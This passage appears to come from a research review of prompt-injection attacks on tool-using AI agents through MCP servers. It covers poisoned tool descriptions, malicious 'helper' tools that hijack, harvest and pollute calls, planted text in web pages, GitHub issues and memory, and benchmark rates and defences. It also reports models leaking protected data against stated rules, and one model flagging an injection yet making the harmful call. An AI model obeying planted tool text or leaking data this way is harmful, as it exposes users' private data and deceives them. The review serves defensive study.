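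Attacks that altered an argument of a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7 per cent. Attacks that made the agent add an unrelated call whenever the user did something similar succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that an altered argument is harder for a model to detect because the call still matches the request overall.

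Effective descriptions stated when a rule applied and gave a plausible reason for it. The researchers also took planted commands from an older benchmark's tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. On one model, these commands succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for purpose-written descriptions. A bare command in a list of tools has no connection to anything the user asks for later, and the model mostly ignores it. Success rates for commands planted in tool results therefore can't be used to estimate success rates for descriptions.

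*MCPTox* recorded the tool calls that models proposed but did not run them, and it tested models from 2025 or earlier. Shaikh and Montaruli ran real tools in July 2026. They gave each agent a trusted server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. They tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through the eleven frameworks and through OpenAI's interface without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Of the combinations that produced a verdict, 22.9 per cent were vulnerable.

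That figure covers more than cross-tool contamination. Some scenarios put the attack in a tool's result instead of its description, and in about half of the vulnerable cases the agent sent data to a tool on the malicious server itself. The clearest evidence comes from 742 cases, about 8 per cent of all verdicts, in which a web request reached the attacker's test address. Only the trusted server's tools could make such a request, so text from the malicious server must have changed how the agent used them. In 255 of those cases the request contained the secret.

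The model mattered much more than the framework. Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23 and 26 per cent, and the exceptions came from side effects of their design. One framework, for example, refused to register two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 scenarios. Among models, the rates ran from 0.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon's Nova Pro:

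| Model | Vulnerable cases |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

*MCPTox* had found that more capable models were often easier to manipulate. That no longer holds for all models. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, although the reverse was true of Mistral's. In 4 of the 10 cases in which Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. The scenarios were fixed and used published techniques, which the models may have seen in training, so the low rates are weak evidence of how well the models would resist adaptive attackers.

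### Tools that offer to help other tools

The attacks described so far all depend on a sentence that looks suspicious once somebody reads it. Li and colleagues avoided this by describing their malicious tools as preparing the input of a popular tool or checking its output. These descriptions contain no order to ignore the user or to send anything to a stranger. The model, which does the planning in these agents, adds the malicious tool to the task because it looks like a useful step.

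Their YouTube example, mentioned earlier as a case of false values, depends on an awkward input format. LangChain's YouTube search tool accepts a single piece of text consisting of search words, a comma and the number of videos wanted. The malicious helper's description offers to put requests into this format. A search then runs as follows:

1. The user asks for videos about a presidential candidate.
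2. The agent notices the format requirement and calls the helper, passing it the topic and the number.
3. The helper forwards both to the attacker's server.
4. If the topic doesn't interest the attacker, the server returns the same words, correctly formatted. If it is the targeted candidate, the server returns words about a scandal instead.
5. The agent passes the returned text to the YouTube tool, which searches for it correctly and returns the videos.

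Li and colleagues distinguish three effects. *Hijacking* changes the order of calls, so that the agent calls the helper first instead of calling the search tool alone. *Harvesting* collects data, here by forwarding the user's topic. *Polluting* corrupts data, here by substituting the server's own search words. The helper can harvest without polluting, or do only its advertised job for months. Because the attacker's server controls this behavior, inspecting the tool's code might show only that it sends a request and returns the answer.

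A helper can also run after its target. One of the researchers' tools was described as validating financial data but raised the stock prices it received by 10 per cent. A harvesting helper that runs after its target can access whatever the target has returned. Another helper was described as checking whether a place the user had typed matched the user's current address, and its argument description specified that address. The agent supplied the address if it was anywhere in the context.

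An agent may call a helper tool even when it already has the knowledge the helper offers. In one test, the target was a news tool that requires a company's stock ticker, the short code under which its shares trade. GPT-4o-mini knew the tickers and could use the news tool unaided, but once a ticker lookup tool was available, it called that tool first. Looking up such information is generally sensible because a model's own knowledge goes out of date, so a careful planner has no obvious reason to avoid the helper.

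Unlike the addition tool in the Cursor experiment, these helpers have to run before they can harvest or pollute anything, so their calls appear in the log but look like an ordinary part of the task.

### The Chord scanner

Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to find out how many real tools were vulnerable to this attack. Chord generates helper tools for a given target and tests them. GPT-4o wrote the helpers and powered the agents under attack. For each target, Chord created one helper to run before it and one to run after it, and tested each in five rounds with different user requests. If the agent called a helper in fewer than three rounds, Chord could rewrite the helper's description and try again. It then tested harvesting and polluting in the same way.

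The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, another agent framework, and tested the 66 they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment. They confirmed the results by hand.

| Effect | Helper before the target | Helper after the target | Either position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 47 tools | 35 tools | 50 tools |
| Harvesting | 45 tools | 31 tools | 48 tools |
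| Polluting | 35 tools | 25 tools | 45 tools |

Li and colleagues give the totals as 75, 72 and 68 per cent. All three are shares of the 66 tools, not of the 50 that a helper hijacked. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in a single round out of five, in either position. That is a generous standard. If an attack works one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in five rounds is

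1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

so a fairly unreliable attack would often put a tool on the list. For hijacking, the standard hardly matters, because the typical success rate was much higher. Among the hijacked tools in each framework, the median was five rounds out of five with the helper in front, and three or four out of five with the helper behind. Polluting was less dependable. In half of the vulnerable LangChain and Llama-Index tools, it worked in two or more rounds.

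Li and colleagues' project site lists Chord's results for individual tools. For the YouTube search tool, the helper that ran before the search entered the task and harvested data every time but never polluted the results, while the helper that ran after it polluted them every time. The hand-built demonstration had polluted the results by running before the search, so Chord's failure to do so shows a limit of the automatic attack rather than that the YouTube tool is safe.

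The harvesting total also needs careful interpretation, because it includes data of no obvious value as well as medical searches and home addresses. For example, one of the vulnerable tools only makes the agent pause, and its helper was a "DurationValidator". A tool that offers to format a query must also receive the query. Whether this is theft depends on what the supplier then does with the query, which no test of the agent can measure.

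### Defences against helper tools

Li and colleagues repeated the attacks on ten of the hijacked tools with existing defences in place. Spotlighting put delimiters around tool results. An injection detector, a small model trained to recognise planted instructions, checked the same results. A tool filter used a model to remove tools not needed for the user's request. AirGap, a method for protecting private data, removed unnecessary information from tool-call arguments. The success rates below are percentages, with the helper before and after its target.

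| Defence | Hijacking, before / after | Harvesting, before / after | Polluting, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 / 73 | 49 / 46 | 18 / 41 |
| Spotlighting | 60 / 79 | 59 / 40 | 19 / 35 |
| Injection detector | 77 / 76 | 50 / 61 | 20 / 29 |
| Tool filter | 67 / 57 | 51 / 61 | 13 / 43 |
| AirGap | 66 / 74 | 55 / 44 | 11 / 47 |

No defence lowered all the rates. Each hijacking figure came from only about 50 attempts, so even the largest falls in hijacking, of about 17 points, could be due to chance. Spotlighting and the detector failed because they examine results, and a helper's results contain only data in the promised format. The text that brought the helper into the task is in its description. AirGap let the data through because the data fitted the task.

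According to Li and colleagues, the tool filter was the most effective of the four defenses, but it was also the one that interfered with ordinary work. For a question about stock prices, it removed both the malicious helper and the search engine. The researchers could also defeat it by saying in the helper's description that the tool was necessary. IsolateGPT and ACE, two systems that keep tools apart while they run, still admitted malicious tools at the planning stage.

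An alternative is to scan the descriptions themselves. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions, six of them for naming a sibling tool. It missed attacks phrased as statements of policy or written in another language. It would presumably also miss a helper that merely offers to format a search. Li and colleagues found popular, harmless tools whose descriptions contain emphatic instructions to always use them, so emphasis doesn't reliably indicate malice.

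### Helper tools and newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the results may not carry over to current models. Li and colleagues also tried their LangChain helpers on two other models. Helpers placed before the target succeeded 75 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 58 per cent with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and 26 per cent with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They attribute the differences to reasoning ability, because the weakest model often failed to understand that one tool was meant to prepare another's input. If so, more capable models would be more exposed. But GPT-4o wrote the helpers, and Chord tuned them against that model, which could explain part of the gap.

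Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 test is the closest comparison on newer models, but it relied on explicit instructions and did not include helpers of this kind. The low rates for Anthropic's latest models show that they usually refuse when a tool's description tells them to send a secret file to a stranger. Declining a plausible formatting tool would require a different judgement, because the model would have to decide that the tool was unnecessary, or that its supplier should not see the data, when nothing in the description looked wrong.

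## How a tool's result steers later calls

A trustworthy tool can return untrustworthy content. The office assistant's web reader may come from an honest vendor, have a description that covers only web reading, and run code that only fetches a page and returns the text. If somebody has planted a line on the supplier's page, the web reader still returns that line along with the rest.

Suppose the planted line asks, as before, for a list of customers with any notes about the page, and also for a copy to an address that the supplier controls. The attack then runs as follows:

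1. The assistant calls the web reader with the page's address.
2. The web reader returns the page, and the supplier's line joins the employee's request in the context.
3. The model queries the customer database, which returns the list.
4. The model calls the email tool with the notes, the list and an extra recipient.

All three tools worked correctly. Inspecting the web reader before installing it would not have helped, because the harmful text arrived only when the assistant used it.

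In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how readily MCP servers pass on text from their surroundings to the model. They put distinctive marker strings into files, settings and tool arguments, ran the servers, and looked for the markers in output that a model would read. In their most thorough pass, they ran servers from 33 software repositories and found markers in the output of servers from 12 of them. The true share is probably higher, since they avoided calls with side effects and could recognise only near-verbatim copies. Passing on text is not in itself a defect, since some servers, such as file readers, exist to do it.

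### Four effects on later calls

Planted text in a result can change what the agent does next in four ways, and some are easier to spot than others.

| Effect | In the office assistant | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A new call appears | It queries the customer database | The task did not need the database |
| An argument of a planned call changes | The email goes to the supplier instead of the colleague | The employee named a different recipient |
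| Private data enters an argument | The email contains customers' names | Notes on delivery terms have no use for them |
| The task changes without an open command | The notes report that the company has accepted the new terms | Very little |

In the last case, the page falsely states that the company's purchasing department has agreed to the terms, but it contains no instruction. The supplier is the proper source for the terms, but not for whether the company has accepted them. The email still goes to the right colleague, through the expected tool, and reads like the summary the employee wanted. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know who can accept terms on the company's behalf.

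### The GitHub case

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) presents the best-known demonstration, which combined new tool calls with private data in a tool call's argument. It involves GitHub, where developers keep software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue.

The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. The test account held a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories. Playing the attacker, the researchers opened an issue on the game that looked like a friendly suggestion, as Willison shows in a blog post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They complained in the issue that the project's author lacked recognition and asked for a chapter about the author, based on the README files (introductory notes) in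 all of the author's repositories.

The account's owner then asked Claude to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the planted issue, read the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository. The pull request, which anyone could read, gave details of the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

Here the agent followed an instruction and became a confused deputy, using the owner's access on a stranger's behalf. The set-up had all three elements that *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies as dangerous in combination: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. All the tools came from one server, so keeping servers apart would have made no difference. Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation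 before each call by default, but many users choose to always allow a tool and stop watching what it does.

The demonstration used one model from May 2025, and the researchers gave no success rate, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, which closes off one kind of leak. But a credential scanner would presumably miss a salary or a plan to move abroad, because these appear as ordinary prose.

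PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a similar leak from Rovo, Atlassian's AI agent. After an indirect prompt injection, Rovo leaked the contents of Jira tickets and Confluence documents, where companies keep their tasks and internal notes, to the attacker's logs. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the organisation's controls on web search did not stop the leak.

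### Private data in tool arguments

An agent can leak data without making an extra call if the data is already in its context and the next call has a field for it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this from August 2026. The agent had to fill in a tool call that prepared a product offer. Its context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which it was allowed to see but not to pass on. A memo of the kind an attacker might plant claimed that the fields were mandatory, for example for a compliance review.

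The researchers varied the pressure to fill in the fields over six levels and the strictness of the privacy rule over four. They ran each combination once on each of five models, for 120 sessions. In 60 of them, the model copied at least one of the four protected values into the arguments, and it copied an average of 3.25 values in those sessions.

| Privacy rule shown to the model | Sessions with a leak |
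|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four fields without authorisation | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them for this purpose and destination, whatever a memo says | 8 of 30 |

Models broke a stated rule in 40 of 90 sessions. Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models never leaked, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions overall and never wrote that they were making an exception to the policy, so a user who saw only their prose might not have noticed the leaks.

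It is less clear how much of this the memo caused. At the lowest pressure level there was no memo, only empty fields, and Dong and colleagues did not report leaks by pressure level. Some models may fill in any blank they can, which can move data from one server to another without an attacker. The memo was also part of the prompt, not a tool result, and the researchers captured the arguments locally and did not send them. The lowest leak rate, 5 of 24 sessions for Claude Haiku 4.5, is partly an artefact because 10 of that model's responses contained no readable arguments, which counted as sessions without a leak.

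### Tampering with the task in progress

Most injection tests use commands that divert the agent to a different task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the agent stays on its task but the planted text spoils the outcome. As with contamination, the criterion is the source's authority. Text counts as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, whether or not it contains an instruction.

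The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated workplaces: a company's office software, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. In each case, the attacker can write only where someone in that role normally could, and the user's request makes clear which source settles the disputed point. In 52 cases, the harm is a discrete choice, such as the wrong amount or recipient. In the other 38, the harm is in text the agent writes, such as the body of an email.

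In one case, the user tells the agent to refund a damaged item and to take the amount from the marketplace's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes planted text in favour of $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so the correct call and the manipulated one differ only in the amount.

The researchers wrote up to six kinds of planted text for each case, all aimed at the same harmful outcome. They ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 11.1 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 per cent on DeepSeek V3.1. They then added a filter, a model that reads tool results and deletes passages that look like injections.

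| Subject of the planted text | In the refund case | Success, no defence | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A direct request for the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Rule for deciding | An invented policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A warning that a lower refund will lead to a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | A claim that the system cannot process less | 19.0% | 3.9% |
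| Meaning of a figure | A claim that the recorded amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current facts | A false statement of the authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without the filter, false statements about current facts did not clearly work better than direct requests. The gap was 3.6 points, with an uncertainty range of −3.4 to +10.9. The filter creates the difference between them. On the two models the researchers examined closely, it completely removed 78 to 85 per cent of direct requests, but only 26 to 34 per cent of false claims about current facts or the meaning of a figure.

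Tampering without a command is the hardest of the four effects to detect. A buyer's evidence normally includes statements about the refund total, so a malicious one stands out less than a command addressed to the agent would. To recognise the attack, a filter has to apply the rule that the order record, not the buyer, determines the amount. Restricting the agent's tools does not help much either. A defence that limited the agent to the tools and argument formats needed for the task left the attack success rate at 15.4 per cent, because the task required the refund tool and the agent had to look up the amount during the task.

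A dispute over a used camera shows the difference on a small scale. A planted order to deny the refund worked on none of the five models, while an invented report from the manufacturer's service centre worked on three. However, results for single texts vary unpredictably, and a longer text that challenged the buyer's measurements in several ways failed on all five.

The 17 per cent figure could be too high or too low for ordinary use. It could be too high because Zhang and colleagues matched each planted text to a task it could affect, whereas a real attacker has to guess what the user will ask. But their user requests made clear which source had the final say, and when the two closely examined models resisted an attack, they cited that source about 99 per cent of the time. An employee who asks for a summary of a web page rarely says which source has the final say, and an agent without that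 guidance might do worse.

### False data from a server that starts out honest

In the cases so far, a trustworthy tool relayed someone else's text. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that are themselves malicious but return correct results for the first few calls, so anyone who tests one before deployment sees only correct results. The paper cites a real precedent from 2025, the email package postmark-mcp, which had a clean record over fifteen versions before an update began sending users' messages to an outsider.

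The benchmark has 360 cases, with ten tasks for each of nine attacks in four fields, including financial analysis and navigation. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false version without flagging it. The average success rate across six models was 69.5 per cent, ranging from 60.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 74.1 per cent for GPT-4.1.

That average combines two very different results, because agents accepted most false data but refused most planted instructions. They accepted 90.6 per cent of results in which the server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's shares, and 87.9 per cent of those in which it reversed the meaning, for instance by turning a pass into a fail. Single-step attempts to extract secrets such as access keys succeeded only 5 to 11 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The exception to this low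 success rate was an attack that collected secrets in small pieces over many calls, which never worked on GPT-5 but succeeded 54.8 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the successful attacks were false values from the proper source, which fall outside the definition of contamination. Each agent was also connected to only one server and had little to check the data against. The 69.5 per cent average includes an attack in which the server withheld its data, which succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on every model, although no agent could have recovered the missing data. The average therefore measures how readily agents accept what their sources return, rather than how often one tool takes control of another. A false value can still give one tool control of another if the agent passes it to a tool that acts on it.

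Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase makes the agent less likely to question later results. They may be right, but they report no comparison with a server that returns false results from the first call, so their figures don't show whether the honest phase affected the agents. Their defence, SHIELD, uses the early results as a baseline and blocks later ones that depart from it. It lowered the average attack success rate to 42.7 per cent, but genuine data about the wrong thing still got through 74.0 per cent of the time, because nothing about the data itself was unusual.

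### How results persist

Old results usually stay in the message list, so the supplier's page can also affect an email that the employee requests an hour later. In a long session, the software may replace old messages with a summary to save space, but the summary can still paraphrase a planted line, and it can also drop the marker that showed the line came from a tool.

Starting a new session clears the messages but not the saved memory. Suppose a tool result includes a line from a supplier saying that notes about deliveries should also go to the supplier, and the assistant saves this as the employee's preference. If the assistant loads saved memories into its system prompt, the line that first entered the context as tool text, with the lowest priority, will return as system text, with the highest.

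An attack through memory succeeds only if the agent stores the planted content, retrieves it for a later request, and acts on it (*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, 2026). The stored version may differ from the original because the software that writes memories may summarise, filter or rephrase the content.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often an assistant saved a false memory and, separately, how often that memory was later retrieved. They hid text in documents to make the assistant save something false about its user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. When models managed their own memory, the rate at which they saved memories meant to change an agent's actions ranged from 6.5 per cent of attempts (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97.0 per cent (GPT-5.4).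 A separate memory manager retrieved the false memory at least 94 per cent of the time for later requests on a related subject, and 13 to 18 per cent of the time for unrelated requests.

Once a false memory was in the context of a related task, the models acted on it 60 to 89 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, even though it almost always declined to save such memories. To save one, a model has to follow an instruction in a stranger's document, which models are trained to distrust. Once saved, the memory appears as a note about the model's own user and no longer shows where it came from. Across all three stages, 3 to 66 per cent of these attacks succeeded on related requests, depending on the model.

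The design of the memory system also matters. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, by planting text in one tool result in an agent's first session and then giving the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. Another model rewrote the planted text to suit each system.

| Memory system | Planted content stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks altered | Later tasks altered, rewritten text |
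|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti nearly always stored the planted content but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because it searches for extracted facts about how things are related and does not return the original text. Mem0 extracts facts when it writes, which may be why it often failed to store the content. In both systems, the protection seems to be a side effect of processing that serves another purpose.

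These memories started empty, whereas real assistants' memories are usually fuller. When the researchers loaded about fifty sessions of ordinary conversation beforehand, the planted content competed with much more material and altered between 0 and 5.3 per cent of later tasks. Even so, 45 per cent of the runs with Memora included at least one altered task.

Planted content can also multiply. If an agent acts on a false memory, the record of that session may repeat the planted idea, and the memory system may save it as a new entry. With A-MEM and the original planted text, about 40 per cent of the later tasks that retrieved any planted content retrieved such a copy. Deleting the entry from the first session would not have removed these copies.

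## How the risk changes as more tools are connected

Connecting more tools adds to the risk in two ways. Tools that fetch outside content give attackers more chances to put hostile text in front of the model. An assistant with forty internal tools and no outside content offers an outsider few such chances. Tools that read private data, send messages or change records increase the damage a successful attack can do. An assistant with only a web reader might do little damage even if it reads many hostile pages. The risk can also grow without new tools, because planted text can multiply inside an agent's memory.

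### More hostile texts

Let p be the chance that one hostile text succeeds, and k the number of hostile texts the agent reads. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each hostile read independently has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, 10 hostile reads give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one successful attack, 50 give about 39 per cent, and 200 give about 87 per cent.

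In the formula, k counts only hostile texts. If one page in a thousand contains an attack on AI agents, an assistant would have to read about 50,000 pages to encounter 50 attacks. A new tool adds to k only if it returns text that outsiders can write, as a mailbox does but a currency converter normally does not.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that the results are independent. Published tests of repeated attacks show how inaccurate these assumptions are. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes 25 repeats of five attacks on a model from 2024. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates for 1 and 15 attempts on newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test in which an automated attacker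 made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The prediction column below applies the formula to each average single-attempt success rate.

| Model | Source | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schneier | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
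| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% (7 of 40 scenarios) |

The observed rates are lower because some attacks and tasks are much more dangerous than others. An average of 1 per cent could mean that every attack has a 1 per cent chance on each try, or that one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Someone who tries a single attack 50 times would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the first case, but only a 1 per cent chance in the second. With 50 different attacks, the chance would be 39 per cent in both cases. The formula is therefore a better guide to 50 pages written by unrelated attackers than to one text copied onto 50 pages.

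The same correlation makes a successful attack more serious across many users. In Anthropic's example, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

The formula can also underestimate the risk from adaptive attackers if p was measured with older attacks. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the 2024 model, the success rate rose from 11 per cent for the best existing attack to 81 per cent for the best new one.

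Even within one session, tool results may not be equally risky. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested the same kind of planted text in the first, second or third tool result that an agent received. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the text was in the first result, 4 of 20 when it was in the second and 2 of 20 when it was in the third. The samples are small and the model, GPT-4o-mini, is old, but counting the pages read would not have revealed this difference.

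### More tools to act on

With n servers connected, text from any one of them might change how the agent uses any of the others. That makes

n(n − 1)

ordered pairs, or 20 for five servers and 90 for ten. The order matters because a web page that alters an email is a different problem from an email that alters a web search.

The number of pairs is the number of combinations a reviewer would have to consider. An agent with ten servers has four and a half times as many pairs as an agent with five, but it isn't necessarily four and a half times as dangerous. If only one of five servers is malicious, it is the source in four of the 20 pairs. With one malicious server, that number grows linearly as servers are added, while the total number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of servers.

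Many pairs are also harmless. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for the three abilities that Willison warned against combining. Of these servers, 121 could bring in outside content, 149 could reach private data and 89 could send data over the network, but only two could do all three. Reviewing one server at a time would therefore rarely find everything needed for a theft, although a user could combine all three abilities by connecting two or three ordinary servers. The office assistant has all three with a web reader, a customer database and an email tool.

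A larger scan shows why testing tools individually can miss a problem. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) used program analysis and a language model to look for security weaknesses in 10,121 MCP servers, and produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 of them about chains of tools. The researchers checked 150 reports by hand and confirmed 124, including 19 about chains. They could not reproduce the effect in any of those 19 by running only the last tool in the chain. Chains can work through shared files or other stored state as well as through the model's context, so the 8,422 reports are not a count of cross-tool contamination.

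Adding tools can make an attack fail if it was designed for an agent with fewer. *SEAL* (2026) optimised an attack for an agent with three tools and then tried it on agents with more. It worked moderately often with four or five tools but never with 20. After the researchers optimised it again for larger sets of tools, it succeeded 66.67 per cent of the time with 20. They tested only one small model and one scenario, but the result suggests that having many tools doesn't protect an agent from an attacker who has planned for them.

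Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, a report by the security firm Pynt, gives widely quoted "high-risk" shares of 9 per cent for one server, 52 per cent for three and 92 per cent for ten. These shares are based on ratings of what combinations of servers could allow, not on measured attacks, although VentureBeat reported them as probabilities of exploitation. A high-risk combination may never be attacked, or may resist the attacks it does face.

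### A test with one to five servers

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) tested attacks on agents connected to different numbers of servers. It used 847 attack scenarios, most adapted from two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Their servers handled files, software repositories, a database and Slack messages, and a fifth server was built for attacks.

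In the test that varied the number of servers, the attacker always controlled exactly one. The cascade rate is the share of attacks that also compromised the operation of other servers.

| Servers connected | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Cascade rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 52.2% | not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 41.6% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 32.9% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 21.7% | 72.4% |

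The accumulation formula cannot explain the increase as it would for an agent reading more hostile pages, because the number of hostile servers stayed at one. The extra servers gave the attacker more targets. The attack's failure rate fell from 52.2 to 21.7 per cent, by roughly a fifth for each server added. This would be expected if each new server had about a 20 per cent chance of offering something that an otherwise unsuccessful attack could use. But four figures are too few to establish such a rule or to predict what would happen with 20 servers.

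The figures themselves are also open to doubt, because the paper gives no confidence intervals and does not report how many trials each row is based on or which servers were connected at each step. The choice of servers matters because adding Slack, which can send data out, should increase the risk more than adding another place to read files. The one-server figure of 47.8 per cent is also identical to the paper's general result for indirect injection through MCP. If Maloyan and Namiot reused that result, the first row may cover a different mix of attacks from the other rows, and some of the apparent rise would come from that difference.

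Cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time with MCP and 19.7 per cent of the time when the same tools were connected through direct function calls. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the gap to MCP's lack of isolation between servers, but direct function calls normally put all their results into one context too. If the tools, planted texts and prompts were the same in both arrangements, as the paper states, the model should have read much the same text, so it is unclear why the attacks succeeded three times as often with MCP.

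### The price of isolation

Maloyan and Namiot also measured what happens when the agent's software restricts the flow of data between servers. In the middle setting, the user has to approve each flow, and in the strict setting, no data passes between servers.

| Isolation | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves flows between servers | 31.7% | 87.4% |
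| Strict | 8.7% | 61.8% |

User approval halved the attacks' success rate and lowered task completion by about 7 percentage points. Strict isolation stopped most of the remaining attacks, but about a third of the tasks that had worked without it failed. The office assistant's task would also fail under strict isolation if its web reader and email tool ran on different servers, because text from the supplier's page could no longer go into the notes.

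Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation was much less effective. It lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3 to 47.2 per cent.

Their proposed remedy is AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol with four main parts:

1. A certificate authority, such as the maker of an agent application, issues each server with a signed certificate listing the kinds of capability it may use.
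2. Each message carries a cryptographic code that proves which server sent it, along with a timestamp and a one-time number that prevent an attacker from sending it again later.
3. When a server asks the host's model to generate text, the request carries the server's name. Three host applications that the researchers examined showed no visible difference between such requests and the user's own.
4. Data may pass from one server to another only with the user's authorisation.

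The fourth part does the most to prevent contamination. A signature can prove that the web reader sent a page, but not whether a sentence on that page should be allowed to change an email. The paper acknowledges that an authorised server with valid credentials can still return malicious content.

The checks add a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message on first contact and 2.4 milliseconds once the host has stored the certificate. In the researchers' evaluation, AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent, and the rate for cross-server attacks from 61.3 to 8.7 per cent.

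The last figure, 8.7 per cent, does not match the described design. AttestMCP asks for user approval by default, and the paper's isolation test gives 31.7 per cent for that setting. The same test gives exactly 8.7 per cent for strict isolation. If the evaluation used strict isolation, the completion rate was 61.8 per cent, and a company that installed AttestMCP with its default settings should expect a figure closer to 31.7 per cent, provided that users read the approval requests carefully. According to the paper, people who see many such requests may approve them out of habit. The evaluation also did not include attackers who adapt to AttestMCP.

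### Evidence from newer models

All three models in *Breaking the Protocol* date from 2024, and injection rates have fallen sharply since then for some developers' models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats that paper's comparison of MCP with other integrations, but its numbers come from the same 847 scenarios, so they add no independent support.

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested nine models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in an environment with 16 MCP servers and 75 tools. They kept the agent software fixed and changed only the model. Across 3,375 trials, attacks succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 44.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6 per cent for Grok 4.3.

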